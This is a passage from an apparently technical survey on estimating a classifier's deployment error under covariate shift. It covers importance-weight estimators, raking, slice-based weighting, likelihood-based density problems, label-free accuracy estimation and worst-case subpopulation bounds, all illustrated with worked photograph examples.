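The method therefore needs a calibrated classifier, meaning that 98% of the inputs it scores at 0.98 come from the target. High accuracy alone is not enough. *KMM-CP* (2026), a paper on prediction sets under covariate shift, notes that classifier-based weights are sensitive to calibration and can vary widely when overlap is limited. The size correction does not remove every effect of unequal sample sizes. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites numerical experiments by Awaya and colleagues in which classifier-based ratios were severely biased when the two samples differed in size or overlapped poorly.

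*Distributional Evaluation* instead estimates the relative density ratio $2w/(w+1)$, which cannot exceed 2. Outputs of 0.98 and 0.99 then give 1.96 and 1.98, so the instability disappears. This suits the paper's purpose of comparing generated data with real data. In validation, the same ratio would reduce the weight of region C from 15 to 1.9. This is equivalent to using the relative weights described earlier, and it has the same bias against under-sampled inputs.

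### Fitting the ratio directly

Several methods fit the weights themselves, without densities or a classifier. Kernel mean matching (KMM) chooses weights that make the source sample resemble the target sample on average. It minimises

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_i w_i\,\phi(x_i)-\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_j \phi(z_j)\Big\|^2$$

where $\phi(x)$ is a list of features of the input. If $\phi(x)$ were just $x$, the method would match the two means. Kimura and Hino point out that matching any finite number of such averages need not lead to the true ratio, even with unlimited data. KMM uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs, to match infinitely many at once. The evaluator sets a limit on each weight and requires the weights to average roughly 1.

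The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) fits a function $\hat w(x)$, often a weighted sum of kernels. The product $\hat w(x)\,q(x)$ should equal the target density, and KLIEP makes it as close as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This comes down to maximising

$$\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_j \log \hat w(z_j)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_i \hat w(x_i)=1$$

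Least-squares importance fitting minimises the squared difference between the fitted and the true weight, averaged over the source. The true weight is unknown, but it drops out of the part that depends on the fit:

$$\tfrac12 E_q\big[(\hat w-w)^2\big]=\tfrac12 E_q\big[\hat w^2\big]-E_p\big[\hat w\big]+\text{constant}$$

The evaluator can compute both expectations on the right as averages over the two samples. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, doesn't require the weights to be positive during fitting, so fitting only involves solving a single system of linear equations.

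Least squares averages the squared error over the source, so errors on under-sampled inputs, which matter most here, count for little. In the photograph example, estimating region C's weight as 10 instead of 15 adds no more to the criterion than estimating region A's as 1.2 instead of 0.67. KLIEP averages the logarithm of the estimated weight over the target, where C makes up 15% of the inputs instead of 1%.

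All three methods still depend on the kernel width. For KLIEP and least squares, the evaluator can choose the width by cross-validation on the inputs alone. Ordinary KMM gives weights only for the source items it was fitted to, so evaluators cannot check it on held-out inputs and often set the width by a rule of thumb.

Guarantees for these estimators usually require the true weights to have an upper limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much earlier work assumes either such a limit or exact knowledge of the density ratio. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) extends the theory to ratios with no limit and finds that the tail of the ratio, meaning how often very large weights occur, is crucial for controlling error. According to *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), no method can efficiently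 estimate a target average from source data without conditions on either the densities or the quantity being averaged.

### A controlled comparison of estimators

In *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift*, an early test, Kouw and Loog (2016) compared several of these methods as tools for validation. They drew 100 source items from two classes, each a Gaussian with variance 1. The target classes had the same means but different variances, up to 4. They trained linear classifiers with different values of a regularisation parameter, chose the value with the lowest weighted validation error, and compared it with the value that worked best on the target.

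Besides KLIEP and KMM, they tried fitting one Gaussian to each sample and dividing one density by the other. They also tried a nearest-neighbour method, which weights each source item by the number of target items closer to it than to any other source item, plus 1. The table gives the chosen parameter, averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Weights used in validation | Target variance 1 (no shift) | Target variance 2 | Target variance 4 |
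|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| KLIEP | 3 | 0 | 17 |
| KMM | 11 | −1 | −14 |
| Ratio of two fitted Gaussians | 6 | 30 | 58 |
| Nearest neighbour | 4 | 33 | 64 |
| True weights | 3 | 46 | 77 |
| Best value for the target | 5 | 102 | 296 |

When the target was wider than the source, every method chose too small a value, and KMM moved in the wrong direction. Even the true weights gave a value that was far too small, so better weight estimates could have corrected only part of the error. At a target variance of 4, the source is half as wide as the target, which is narrow enough to make the mean squared weight infinite, as described earlier, so 100 items are too few even with perfect weights. The reported standard errors are large (50 for the true weights and 26 for nearest neighbour in the last column), so the ranking of the better methods is uncertain.

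Kimura and Hino summarise Kouw and Loog's work as showing that weighted estimates understate the expected error. However, Kouw and Loog recorded the chosen regularisation parameter and did not tabulate the target error of the resulting classifiers, so it is unclear how much choosing too small a value raises that error.

They also used records of heart patients from four hospitals, treating each hospital as the source and each of the others as the target. In seven of the 12 pairs, the best parameter was 500, the largest value they tried. The weighted methods gave values between −15 and 44, often close to the unweighted choice. In two pairs the best mean value was negative, with a very large standard error, so the parameter was not underestimated in every pair. Nobody knew whether covariate shift held between the hospitals, so even correct weights might have failed.

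### Perfect separation and too many features

A classifier that separates source from target perfectly gives useless weights, because it assigns every source item an output of 0 and so a weight of 0. Adding features usually makes the two sets easier to separate, which can be mistaken for an improvement.

In practice the outputs are only close to 0, and the result depends on the software's stopping rule. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) considers Gaussians with means $m$ and $-m$ and a variance of 1, for which the logarithm of the true ratio is a straight line with slope $2m$. If $m$ is 3, the slope is 6, but 100 items from each distribution will usually not overlap. Logistic regression fits such a line, and without overlap a steeper line can always fit better, so the estimated slope grows towards infinity. If the evaluator rescales the weights to average 1, the source item nearest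 the target receives almost all the weight.

The feature that separates the sets may have nothing to do with the model's errors. For example, validation photographs might be in one file format and users' photographs in another. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) simulated this by adding a meaningless feature that was always 1 in the target and rarely 1 in the source. Without this feature, the relative error of the classifier-based estimate was 0.01. As the feature became rarer in the source, the error grew and eventually exceeded the original difference between source and target.

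Even when each feature matters a little, overlap becomes less plausible as the number of features grows. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows this for medical and social studies that compare treated with untreated people, the two groups that correspond to target and source here. Useful guarantees require strict overlap, meaning overlap with an upper limit on the weights.

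Suppose that no weight exceeds $M$. The mean squared weight is then at most $M$ as well, and an argument from D'Amour and colleagues limits how far the source and target means can differ. For $d$ uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1 in the source, the average difference per feature is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{M-1}{d}}$$

If the largest weight is 15, as in the photograph example, the limit is 0.37 standard deviations for 100 features and 0.04 for 10,000. The evaluator would have to believe that source and target are almost identical in nearly every feature. The limit is looser if the features are strongly correlated, because many of them then repeat the same information.

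The accuracy of the source-versus-target classifier gives a quick check on overlap. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, strict overlap with limit $M$ implies that no classifier can be right more than $1-1/(2M)$ of the time on new items. If one is right 99% of the time, some true weight must be at least 50. Evaluators often respond by trimming, which discards inputs for which the classifier is nearly certain. At 99% accuracy, a result of D'Amour and colleagues implies that if the evaluator keeps only inputs with classifier outputs between 0.1 and 0.9, at most 10% of the pooled data will remain, and the estimate will describe those inputs instead of deployment.

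Using fewer features for validation risks leaving out one that affects errors and has shifted, in which case the covariate shift assumption no longer holds for the features that remain. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same tension in causal studies, where using more features makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing but makes overlap less plausible.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, took a different approach, aimed at estimating ratios between very different distributions. In their experiments, ordinary classifiers gave poor ratios once the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeded about 20 nats. This divergence is the average logarithm of the weight over target inputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. In one test, even a classifier with a single adjustable parameter and 10,000 samples gave an estimate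 far from the truth. The remedy is to build a chain of intermediate data sets, estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results:

$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)}=\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}$$

*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that the evaluator trains each link on its own intermediate data but then applies it to inputs from the original distributions. Rhodes and colleagues had noted this mismatch and reported no trouble from it in their experiments. The dispute hardly matters for validation. At a divergence of 20 nats, a typical target input has a weight of around half a billion, and estimating that weight accurately would not add any labelled items where they are needed.

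### Raking to known totals

An evaluator who has only totals for the target can use calibration weighting, or raking, which survey statisticians developed to make a sample agree with known population figures. Brenning and Suesse, who apply it to maps, write the requirement as

$$\sum_i w_i\,g(x_i)=m,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

where $g(x)$ records which categories an input belongs to and $m$ lists the known target shares of those categories. They use raking because density ratios over many features are hard to estimate and often unstable, while a few totals are easy to match.

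The team sorts a different set of 1,000 validation photographs by time of day and weather. It knows that 30% of users' photographs are taken at night and 40% in rainy weather, but not how many are both. Raking first scales the weights so that night photographs count for 300 in 1,000, then scales them again so that rainy ones count for 400. The second step changes the night total, so raking repeats the two steps until both totals are correct.

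| Kind of photograph | Validation items | Error rate | After matching night | After matching rain | Final count | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 700 | 2% | 544 | 401 | 375 | 0.54 |
| Day, rain | 200 | 6% | 156 | 335 | 325 | 1.62 |
| Night, dry | 90 | 10% | 270 | 199 | 225 | 2.49 |
| Night, rain | 10 | 50% | 30 | 65 | 75 | 7.55 |

The unweighted error is 4.0%, and the raked error is 8.7%. Raking makes each weight the product of one factor for time of day and another for weather, so a few totals are enough to set all the weights.

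However, the two known totals are compatible with rainy nights making up anywhere from 0% to 30% of deployment, and so with any deployment error from 6.0% to 16.8%. Raking gives a share of 7.5% because it assumes that night and rain are associated in deployment as they are in the validation set. If the true share is 20%, the deployment error is 13.2%. If the effects of night and rain were additive, a rainy night would have an error rate of 14%, and the deployment error would be 6.0% whatever the share.

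Raking can also conceal a missing group. If the validation set had no photographs of rainy nights, raking could still match both totals by giving more weight to dry nights and rainy days. The weighted set would match everything the team knows about the target, and the error estimate would be 6.0%. If the set had no night photographs at all, the equations would have no solution, so the team would discover the gap.

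With a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs, the team could count the rainy nights and match their share too. Weights from counts also prevent a chance shortage of rainy nights in the validation set from lowering the estimated error. If the set contains five rainy nights instead of ten, each gets twice the weight, so the group keeps its correct share, even though the ratio of deployment to validation counts is then a poor estimate of the true density ratio.

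### Weighting by a few chosen slices

In Mandoline, the evaluator writes a handful of yes-or-no rules, called slicing functions, that describe how deployment data is likely to differ from the source data. A rule might check whether a photograph is blurry or whether a sentence contains the word "not". Chen and colleagues use half the source data to estimate weights from the answers to these rules, rather than from the raw inputs, and the other half to compute the weighted score.

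In its simplest form the weight is $\hat w(x)\propto\exp(\delta\cdot\phi(x))$, where $\phi(x)$ holds the answers and selected pairs of answers. The method chooses the coefficients $\delta$ to maximise

$$\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_j \delta\cdot\phi(z_j)-\log\Big(\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_i e^{\delta\cdot\phi(x_i)}\Big)$$

This is KLIEP with an exponential formula for the weight. At the maximum, the weighted source average of every entry in $\phi$ equals its target average, so the solution satisfies the raking equations. Mandoline adds a correction for rules that sometimes give the wrong answer, if the evaluator can say how often they do.

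Chen and colleagues tested it on tasks where they had target labels, so they could check the result. One task used photographs of faces, 1% of them blurry in the source and 30% in the target. Another used online comments, and the mix of social groups mentioned differed between source and target. The hardest was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The source was SNLI, a single-genre data set, and the target was MNLI, which covers many genres. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true target accuracy, in percentage points.

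| Test | Unweighted | Classifier odds | KMM | uLSIF | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry faces (one model) | 1.74 | 0.53 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| Online comments (one model) | 1.62 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| SNLI to MNLI, three answers (eight models) | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| SNLI to MNLI, two answers (eight models) | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

The faces test favours Mandoline, because Chen and colleagues created the shift by changing the share of blurry images and then supplied the blur label as the only slice. KMM and uLSIF left the estimate almost unchanged, as nearly equal weights would. In the comments test, ordinary classifier odds did better than Mandoline. Replacing the exact labels there with simple keyword rules did no harm (the gap was 0.10 points).

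The inference test is more realistic, since nobody controlled how the two data sets differed. In the two-answer version, all three conventional methods were worse than no weighting. In the three-answer version, Mandoline's largest gap for any model was 5.9 points, compared with at least 14.6 for the others. Its nine slices were defined by which answer the model gave and how evenly it spread its probability over the answers. Such slices work only if uncertainty is related to error in the same way in both data sets. If a model is confidently wrong about a new kind of sentence, that sentence would fall into the same slice as familiar ones it confidently gets right.

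Another experiment shows what happens when the slices omit something important. HANS is a set of inference problems in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. Half the time, the second sentence follows from the first. In SNLI, when the words overlap this way, the second sentence almost always follows. Chen and colleagues moved 1% of HANS into the source and estimated accuracy on the rest, adding slices step by step.

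| Slices used | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Overlap of words | 16.9 |
| + signs that the answer is "does not follow" | 11.8 |
| + sentence structure | 6.9 |
| + model uncertainty | 5.9 |
| + output of a source-versus-target classifier | 0.6 |

The classifier in the last row perfectly identified the HANS examples in the source, and used alone it gave a gap of 1.2 points. This perfect separation was harmless because both kinds of problem it separated were present in the source. The good estimate depended on having labels for that 1% of HANS.

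Chen and colleagues also prove an error bound that expresses the trade-off. One term measures how much the properties missing from the slices have shifted, and more data does not reduce it. Another term grows with the largest slice weight and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

The earlier photograph example shows both effects. Suppose that eight of the ten photographs in region C come from lit streets and two from dark countryside, while users take 3% of their photographs on lit streets and 12% in dark countryside. Splitting C into these two settings gives them weights of 3.75 and 60, and reduces the effective sample size from 299 to 119. If the classifier got two of the eight lit-street photographs and both countryside photographs wrong, the estimated deployment error rises from 9.7% to 16.5%. The higher estimate may well be closer to the truth, but 12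 of its 16.5 percentage points come from the two countryside photographs.

### Learned embeddings

Few evaluators can write rules for everything that might change, so they often compare embeddings instead, the lists of numbers a neural network computes to represent inputs. An embedding has fewer dimensions than a photograph has pixels, and its features tend to be more relevant to the task. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, show that reducing the number of features can raise the effective sample size, and recommend doing so before weighting.

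Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues tested weights derived from embeddings on 1,620 ten-second recordings of 15 kinds of place, including indoor and transport settings. They treated the full set as the deployment data, so they knew the true accuracy. They pretended to have labels for only 50 to 1,550 recordings, selected in five ways, and repeated each experiment 500 times. They estimated the weights using kernel densities, logistic regression or distances to nearest neighbours in the embedding space of the classifier under evaluation.

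No method was best in every case. When the selection favoured recordings that were far apart, the plain accuracy was too low, and logistic regression corrected it best for labelled sets of up to 300. When the selection took one central recording from each cluster, logistic regression gave an estimate well above the true accuracy, while the other two methods' estimates stayed close to it. Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues say in their abstract that weighting consistently gives more realistic estimates, but these results depend heavily on how the labelled recordings were chosen.

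The nearest-neighbour corrections may have been mild partly because the formula uses the ratio of two average distances as the weight. In a space of $d$ dimensions, density changes with the $d$th power of distance, so the formula greatly understates large density ratios.

None of the methods helped when the labelled recordings were the ones the classifier was least certain about. Recordings it classified confidently then had little or no chance of entering a small labelled set, so overlap failed. A real validation set can have the same defect if a team built it from cases that users or reviewers flagged as doubtful.

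Embeddings from large general-purpose models can also be used to estimate the weights. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) uses models trained to tell matching pairs of images and captions from mismatched ones, which makes their similarity scores estimates of a density ratio. On synthetic data with a known ratio, estimates from one type of training explained more than 99% of the variation in the true ratios, while those from another, SigLIP, explained between 77% and 99%. Weighting with SigLIP improved results on most of the image tasks but gave no clear gain on a data set of food pictures. These tasks tested weighted training, so the results do not show how accurate a weighted validation score would be.

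Weights based on embeddings can miss differences that matter, because ordinary embeddings discard information. Those of the model under evaluation discard whatever that model ignores. If it represents a dark country road and a lit street in the same way, both get the same weight, even if the model is right about one and wrong about the other. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* avoids this problem by using an invertible network, which loses no information, so the density ratio is the same before and after the transformation. An evaluator can look for missed differences without labels by checking whether the weighted source also matches the target on descriptors not used in the weighting, such as a photograph's brightness or location.

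## What can be said when the deployment distribution is unknown or reaches beyond the data

Before a product is released, a team may have neither a sample of deployment inputs nor any totals from which to estimate weights. A team with unlabelled deployment inputs may find that some are unlike anything it has labelled. In either case, the team can still report a useful figure, but it will depend more on the team's choices and assumptions and less on its data.

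### Choosing a target

For a model used to make a map, the natural target is the average loss over all the locations that need a prediction, with every unit of area counting equally. Brenning and Suesse define deployment risk this way. An evaluator can approximate this average by weighting each validation item by the inverse of the local sampling intensity, which is the expected number of observations per unit of area. If a city has ten measuring stations in 100 square kilometres and the countryside around it has ten in 10,000, each rural station gets 100 times the weight of an urban one.

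Even for a map, weighting by area is a choice, although everyone agrees on what a square kilometre is. Someone using a pollution map to study health might prefer to count every resident equally, which would shift most of the weight back to the city. Counting one-degree by one-degree grid cells equally would give land at 60° north twice the weight of land at the equator, because the northern cells cover half as much ground.

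Images and text have no such unit. An evaluator who wants every part of the input space to count equally might weight each item by the inverse of the estimated input density around it. This is the importance weight for a target distribution that is uniform over the chosen features. But a distribution that is uniform in one set of features may be far from uniform in another.

### How inverse density depends on the units

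Suppose ten validation photographs were taken in light of between 1 and 2 lux, and 90 in light of between 100 and 200 lux. There are then 10 photographs per lux in the dim range and 0.9 in the bright range. The dim photographs are about 11 times as dense, so inverse-density weighting gives each of them about one eleventh of the weight of a bright one. Measuring light in stops, as photographers usually do, reverses the order of the weights. Each stop is a doubling, so both ranges are one stop wide, the densities are 10 and 90 photographs per stop, and each dim photograph gets nine times the weight of a bright one.

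Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, trace this effect to the change-of-variables formula. If $z=f(x)$ is a new scale for a single feature, then

$$p_Z(z)=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Rescaling a feature lowers the density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it pushes them together. Converting metres to feet stretches all distances equally, so relative densities stay the same. With several features, however, converting the units of one can still change kernel and nearest-neighbour density estimates, because these depend on how distances in one feature compare with distances in another.

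Le Lan and Dinh also consider recording each input as its percentile. The density is then the same everywhere, so inverse-density weighting gives every item the same weight and returns the unweighted score. They prove that a suitable change of scale can produce almost any pattern of densities, even when the density model is perfect, so an evaluator could justify almost any set of weights as "inverse density".

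Importance weights do not have this problem once the target is specified, because the factor $|f'(x)|$ appears in both the target and source densities and cancels in their ratio. Le Lan and Dinh note that scoring by density amounts to using a density ratio with a uniform distribution as the unstated second density.

For text, the corresponding choice is how to divide inputs into categories. In the photograph example, weighting regions A, B and C equally gives an error of 17.3%. If the team splits C into lit streets and dark countryside as before, weighting the four categories equally gives an error of 34%. Reporting the error for several plausible mixes at least makes this choice visible.

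### Density models and unfamiliar images

Inverse-density weighting also requires a density estimate. For images, this usually comes from a deep generative model, a neural network trained to assign high density, or likelihood, to examples like those in its training set. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that, for several pairs of data sets, such models assigned higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, contrary to what researchers had hoped.

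A generative model called Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. On average, it gave a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers from another data set, SVHN, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The averages were 2.39 bits per dimension for the house numbers and 3.46 for the photographs, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Inverse-density weights would have given the house numbers practically no weight, although the training data contained none. Two other types of generative model behaved in the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

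Part of the explanation is that house numbers are simpler images. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an earlier decomposition by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For familiar data $P$, unfamiliar data $Q$ and a model $P_\theta$,

$$E_P[\log P_\theta]-E_Q[\log P_\theta]=D(Q\|P_\theta)-D(P\|P_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied the data are. If the unfamiliar data have much lower entropy, the right-hand side can be negative even when the model fits the familiar data well. Kim and Yoon confirmed the role of entropy by adding slight random noise to the house numbers. Above a small noise level, the model separated them almost perfectly from the CIFAR-10 photographs.

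A model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers high likelihood but never generates them. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain why in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. Probability is density multiplied by volume, so the model can have a very high density in a region so thin that it contains almost no probability.

One early remedy was to look for typical likelihoods instead of high ones. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all draws lie about 55 units away. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues therefore test whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual values for familiar data (*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, 2019). They detected the unfamiliar set in several of the difficult cases. Le Lan and Dinh show that this test also depends on the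 scale, because every input is equally typical on the percentile scale.

Later results also vary with the representation. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) reports the same reversal on pixels with a newer type of generative model, but not on the embeddings of some networks. Averaged over four unfamiliar data sets, a randomly chosen familiar image had a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one 93% of the time with embeddings from a network called DINOv2, and 64% of the time with embeddings from one called MAE. Guessing would give 50%.

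In tabular data, reversals seem to be rare. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested 47 tabular data sets in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, and simple likelihood had the best average result of the 14 methods they compared. They attribute this to tabular data having fewer features and weaker correlations between them. However, they count a reversal only when most other methods do clearly better. On one data set, likelihood did worse than guessing, but so did most other methods, so they did not count it as a reversal.

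*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that likelihood is the best possible detector if unfamiliar data are uniformly distributed. This is the same uniform target as before, so the result holds only for the representation in which the unfamiliar data are uniform. Low density in a suitable embedding can help identify inputs to examine, but it does not measure how often users will send them.

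### Why unlabelled inputs do not determine the error

Suppose the team has a large sample of deployment inputs but no correct answers for them. The team can estimate the distribution of inputs from the sample, but the model's error also depends on the correct answers. The team has to infer those from the source data, and different assumptions lead to different error estimates.

Suppose half the patients in a clinic's validation data are ill, and that 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy have a cough. A classifier predicts illness whenever a patient has a cough. It misses 10% of the ill and wrongly flags 30% of the healthy, so its error is 20%. Later the clinic sees that 78% of its patients have a cough, up from 60% in the validation data.

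Under covariate shift, people with a cough are as likely to be ill as before (75%), and so are people without one (12.5%). The error is then 0.78 × 25% + 0.22 × 12.5%, or 22.3%. Under label shift, illness has become more common, but ill people and healthy people are each as likely to cough as before. For 78% of patients to have a cough, 80% must be ill, and the error is 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 30%, or 14%. The same unlabelled data therefore imply that the error has risen under the first assumption and fallen under the second. Without any assumption about the shift, the error could be anything from 0% to 100%.

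In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy can be determined only if the assumptions, the source distribution and the target inputs together determine how correct outputs depend on inputs in the target. Therefore, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. More unlabelled data cannot remove this limit, because the result holds even when the evaluator knows the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly.

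Researchers have mostly studied one cause of change at a time. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that existing estimators make strong assumptions about where a change comes from, and considers cases where the population changes and data quality deteriorates at the same time. In the clinic, staff might have started to record coughs more carefully, and then neither 22.3% nor 14% would be right.

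### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Many classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and the highest is usually called the model's confidence. The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the model's confidence over deployment inputs. This works if the model is calibrated on those inputs, but Garg and colleagues point out that deep models calibrated on source data are seldom calibrated on new kinds of data.

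Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses labelled validation data to choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of items with confidence below $t$ equals the validation error. It then estimates the target error as the share of unlabelled deployment inputs with confidence below $t$. Garg and colleagues also tried a version that measures confidence with a score based on all the probabilities instead of the highest probability alone.

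In the photograph example, the validation error is 3.1%, so the team sets the threshold just above the 31 lowest confidences out of 1,000. Suppose 18 of those 31 photographs are from region A, 9 from B and 4 from C, the same as the number of errors in each region. With deployment shares of 60%, 25% and 15%, about 9.7% of users' photographs will fall below the threshold, and this estimate of the error rate is correct. The 31 photographs need not be the ones the model got wrong, as long as the numbers match in each region.

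The numbers may match overall but not by region. If 22 of the 31 were from A, 8 from B and only 1 from C, the threshold would fit the validation set equally well, but the estimated deployment error would be 5.2%. This would happen if the model were often confident and wrong at night. The team could discover the mismatch by checking each region separately, although ten night photographs would provide only a weak check. Without any labelled night photographs, the team could still get an estimate for them from ATC but could not test it.

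On image and language benchmarks with shifted inputs, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The shifts included artificially degraded images, newly collected versions of old data sets and new subgroups within known classes. This is good evidence that a model's confidence often remains informative when inputs change in these ways. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail for some shifts, as their theorem implies.

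Several later methods address particular weaknesses. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, note that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. Adjusting all confidences the same way can make the difference worse. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate adjustment for each class and combines several measures of confidence. They report that, across six tasks with 6,572 test settings, it reduced estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in segmentation, where a model labels each pixel of an image.

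They were mainly concerned with changes in how the data are acquired, such as a different hospital scanner. A separate adjustment for each class helps if the under-sampled inputs form a class of their own. Night photographs may include every class, so an adjustment fitted mostly to daylight photographs could still be wrong for them.

ATC and MOVAL both rely on the outputs of the model they are evaluating. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that this becomes less reliable as the data shift, because the model's predictions become biased. The paper uses a large general-purpose model as a second source of evidence. The second model helps if it makes different mistakes from the first, which is less likely if its training data also lack the under-sampled inputs.

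*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) instead estimates a radar detector's error rate by comparing its outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. As the mix of predicted labels shifted, this estimate deteriorated less than one based on average confidence, and most of its errors stayed below 10 percentage points. The method appears to assume that the mix of true labels is similar in deployment and training, which is doubtful if the training data under-sample some conditions.

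### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Without any deployment inputs, a team can ask how bad the error would be under the least favourable mix of the inputs it has. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2021), in *Evaluating Model Performance under Worst-Case Subpopulations*, consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the source distribution. The evaluator chooses the attributes $Z$ that define subpopulations, such as time of day or a patient's age. If $\mu(z)$ is the model's expected loss on inputs with attributes $z$, the worst-case risk is

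$$W_\alpha=\max_w\; E_q\big[w(Z)\,\mu(Z)\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad 0\le w\le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\quad E_q[w]=1$$

The formula is the same as for importance weighting, but the weights are chosen to maximize the error, with none above $1/\alpha$. To find the maximum, the evaluator sorts the inputs by expected loss and averages over the fraction $\alpha$ with the highest loss.

In the photograph example, with subpopulations defined by region, the worst 15% of the validation data consists of all of C (1% of the data), all of B (9%) and enough of A to make up the remaining 5%. Its error is (1 × 40% + 9 × 10% + 5 × 2%) / 15, or 9.3%. The table gives the error for other sizes.

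| Minimum size | Largest weight allowed | Worst-case error | Mix that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 3.1% | 90% A, 9% B, 1% C |
| 50% | 2 | 4.2% | 80% A, 18% B, 2% C |
| 15% | 6.7 | 9.3% | 33% A, 60% B, 7% C |
| 6.7% | 15 | 14.5% | 85% B, 15% C |
| 1% | 100 | 40% | C only |

The actual deployment error is 9.7%, which is higher than the worst case for a minimum size of 15%. This is possible because night photographs have a weight of 15 in deployment, while that minimum size allows weights of at most 6.7. To be sure of covering this deployment, the team would have to set the minimum size at 6.7% or less. The 15% minimum is a share of the validation data and is unrelated to region C's 15% share of deployment.

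The choice of attributes matters as much as the size of the subset. If the team could pick out individual photographs, the worst 15% would be 150 photographs containing all 31 errors, an error rate of 20.7%, and the worst 3.1% would have an error rate of 100%. Any classifier with 31 errors would give the same results, so the team would learn nothing about where this one fails. If the team used only a coarse attribute, such as the camera's brand, it could miss the problem at night.

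Critics often object that worst-case figures are too pessimistic to act on. The 14.5% in the table comes from a mix with no daylight photographs, and no ordinary photography product would receive such a mix. A team that rejected every model with a bad worst case at a small enough size might never release anything.

The team can start with the highest error it can accept. If that limit is 10%, the classifier meets it for every subpopulation that makes up at least 13.75% of the validation data, and therefore in any deployment where no region is more than 7.3 times as common as in the validation set. The team can then ask whether night photographs could exceed 7.3% of use. If they could, the worst-case calculation no longer guarantees that the error stays within the limit, though it may still do so, as it does here with a deployment error of 9.7%.

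The team can also rule out mixes it knows to be unrealistic. If it is confident that at least half of use will be in daylight and at most 15% at night, the highest possible error is 0.50 × 2% + 0.35 × 10% + 0.15 × 40%, or 10.5%. This limit is much more useful than 14.5%, and the team can defend each assumption separately.

Sampling error is harder to deal with. If an evaluator compares hundreds of small groups and picks the worst, that group's measured error will tend to be too high, because small groups often look worse than they are by chance. Li, Namkoong and Xia address this by fitting a model that predicts the loss from the attributes and using separate data to evaluate the worst case. They prove that the number of attributes affects the result's accuracy only through how well that model predicts the loss. For region C, the prediction would still be based on ten photographs.

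A worst-case subpopulation is always part of the source distribution. If the validation set contains no night photographs, the worst-case error calculated from the remaining regions cannot exceed the 10% error at dusk, however badly the model performs at night.

### Bounds for regions with no labels

For a region with no labels, the team can calculate the lowest and highest deployment error that its data allow. Suppose a share $u$ of deployment falls in unsampled regions, and the weighted error over the rest is $r$. Then

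$$(1-u)\,r\;\le\;R\;\le\;(1-u)\,r+u$$

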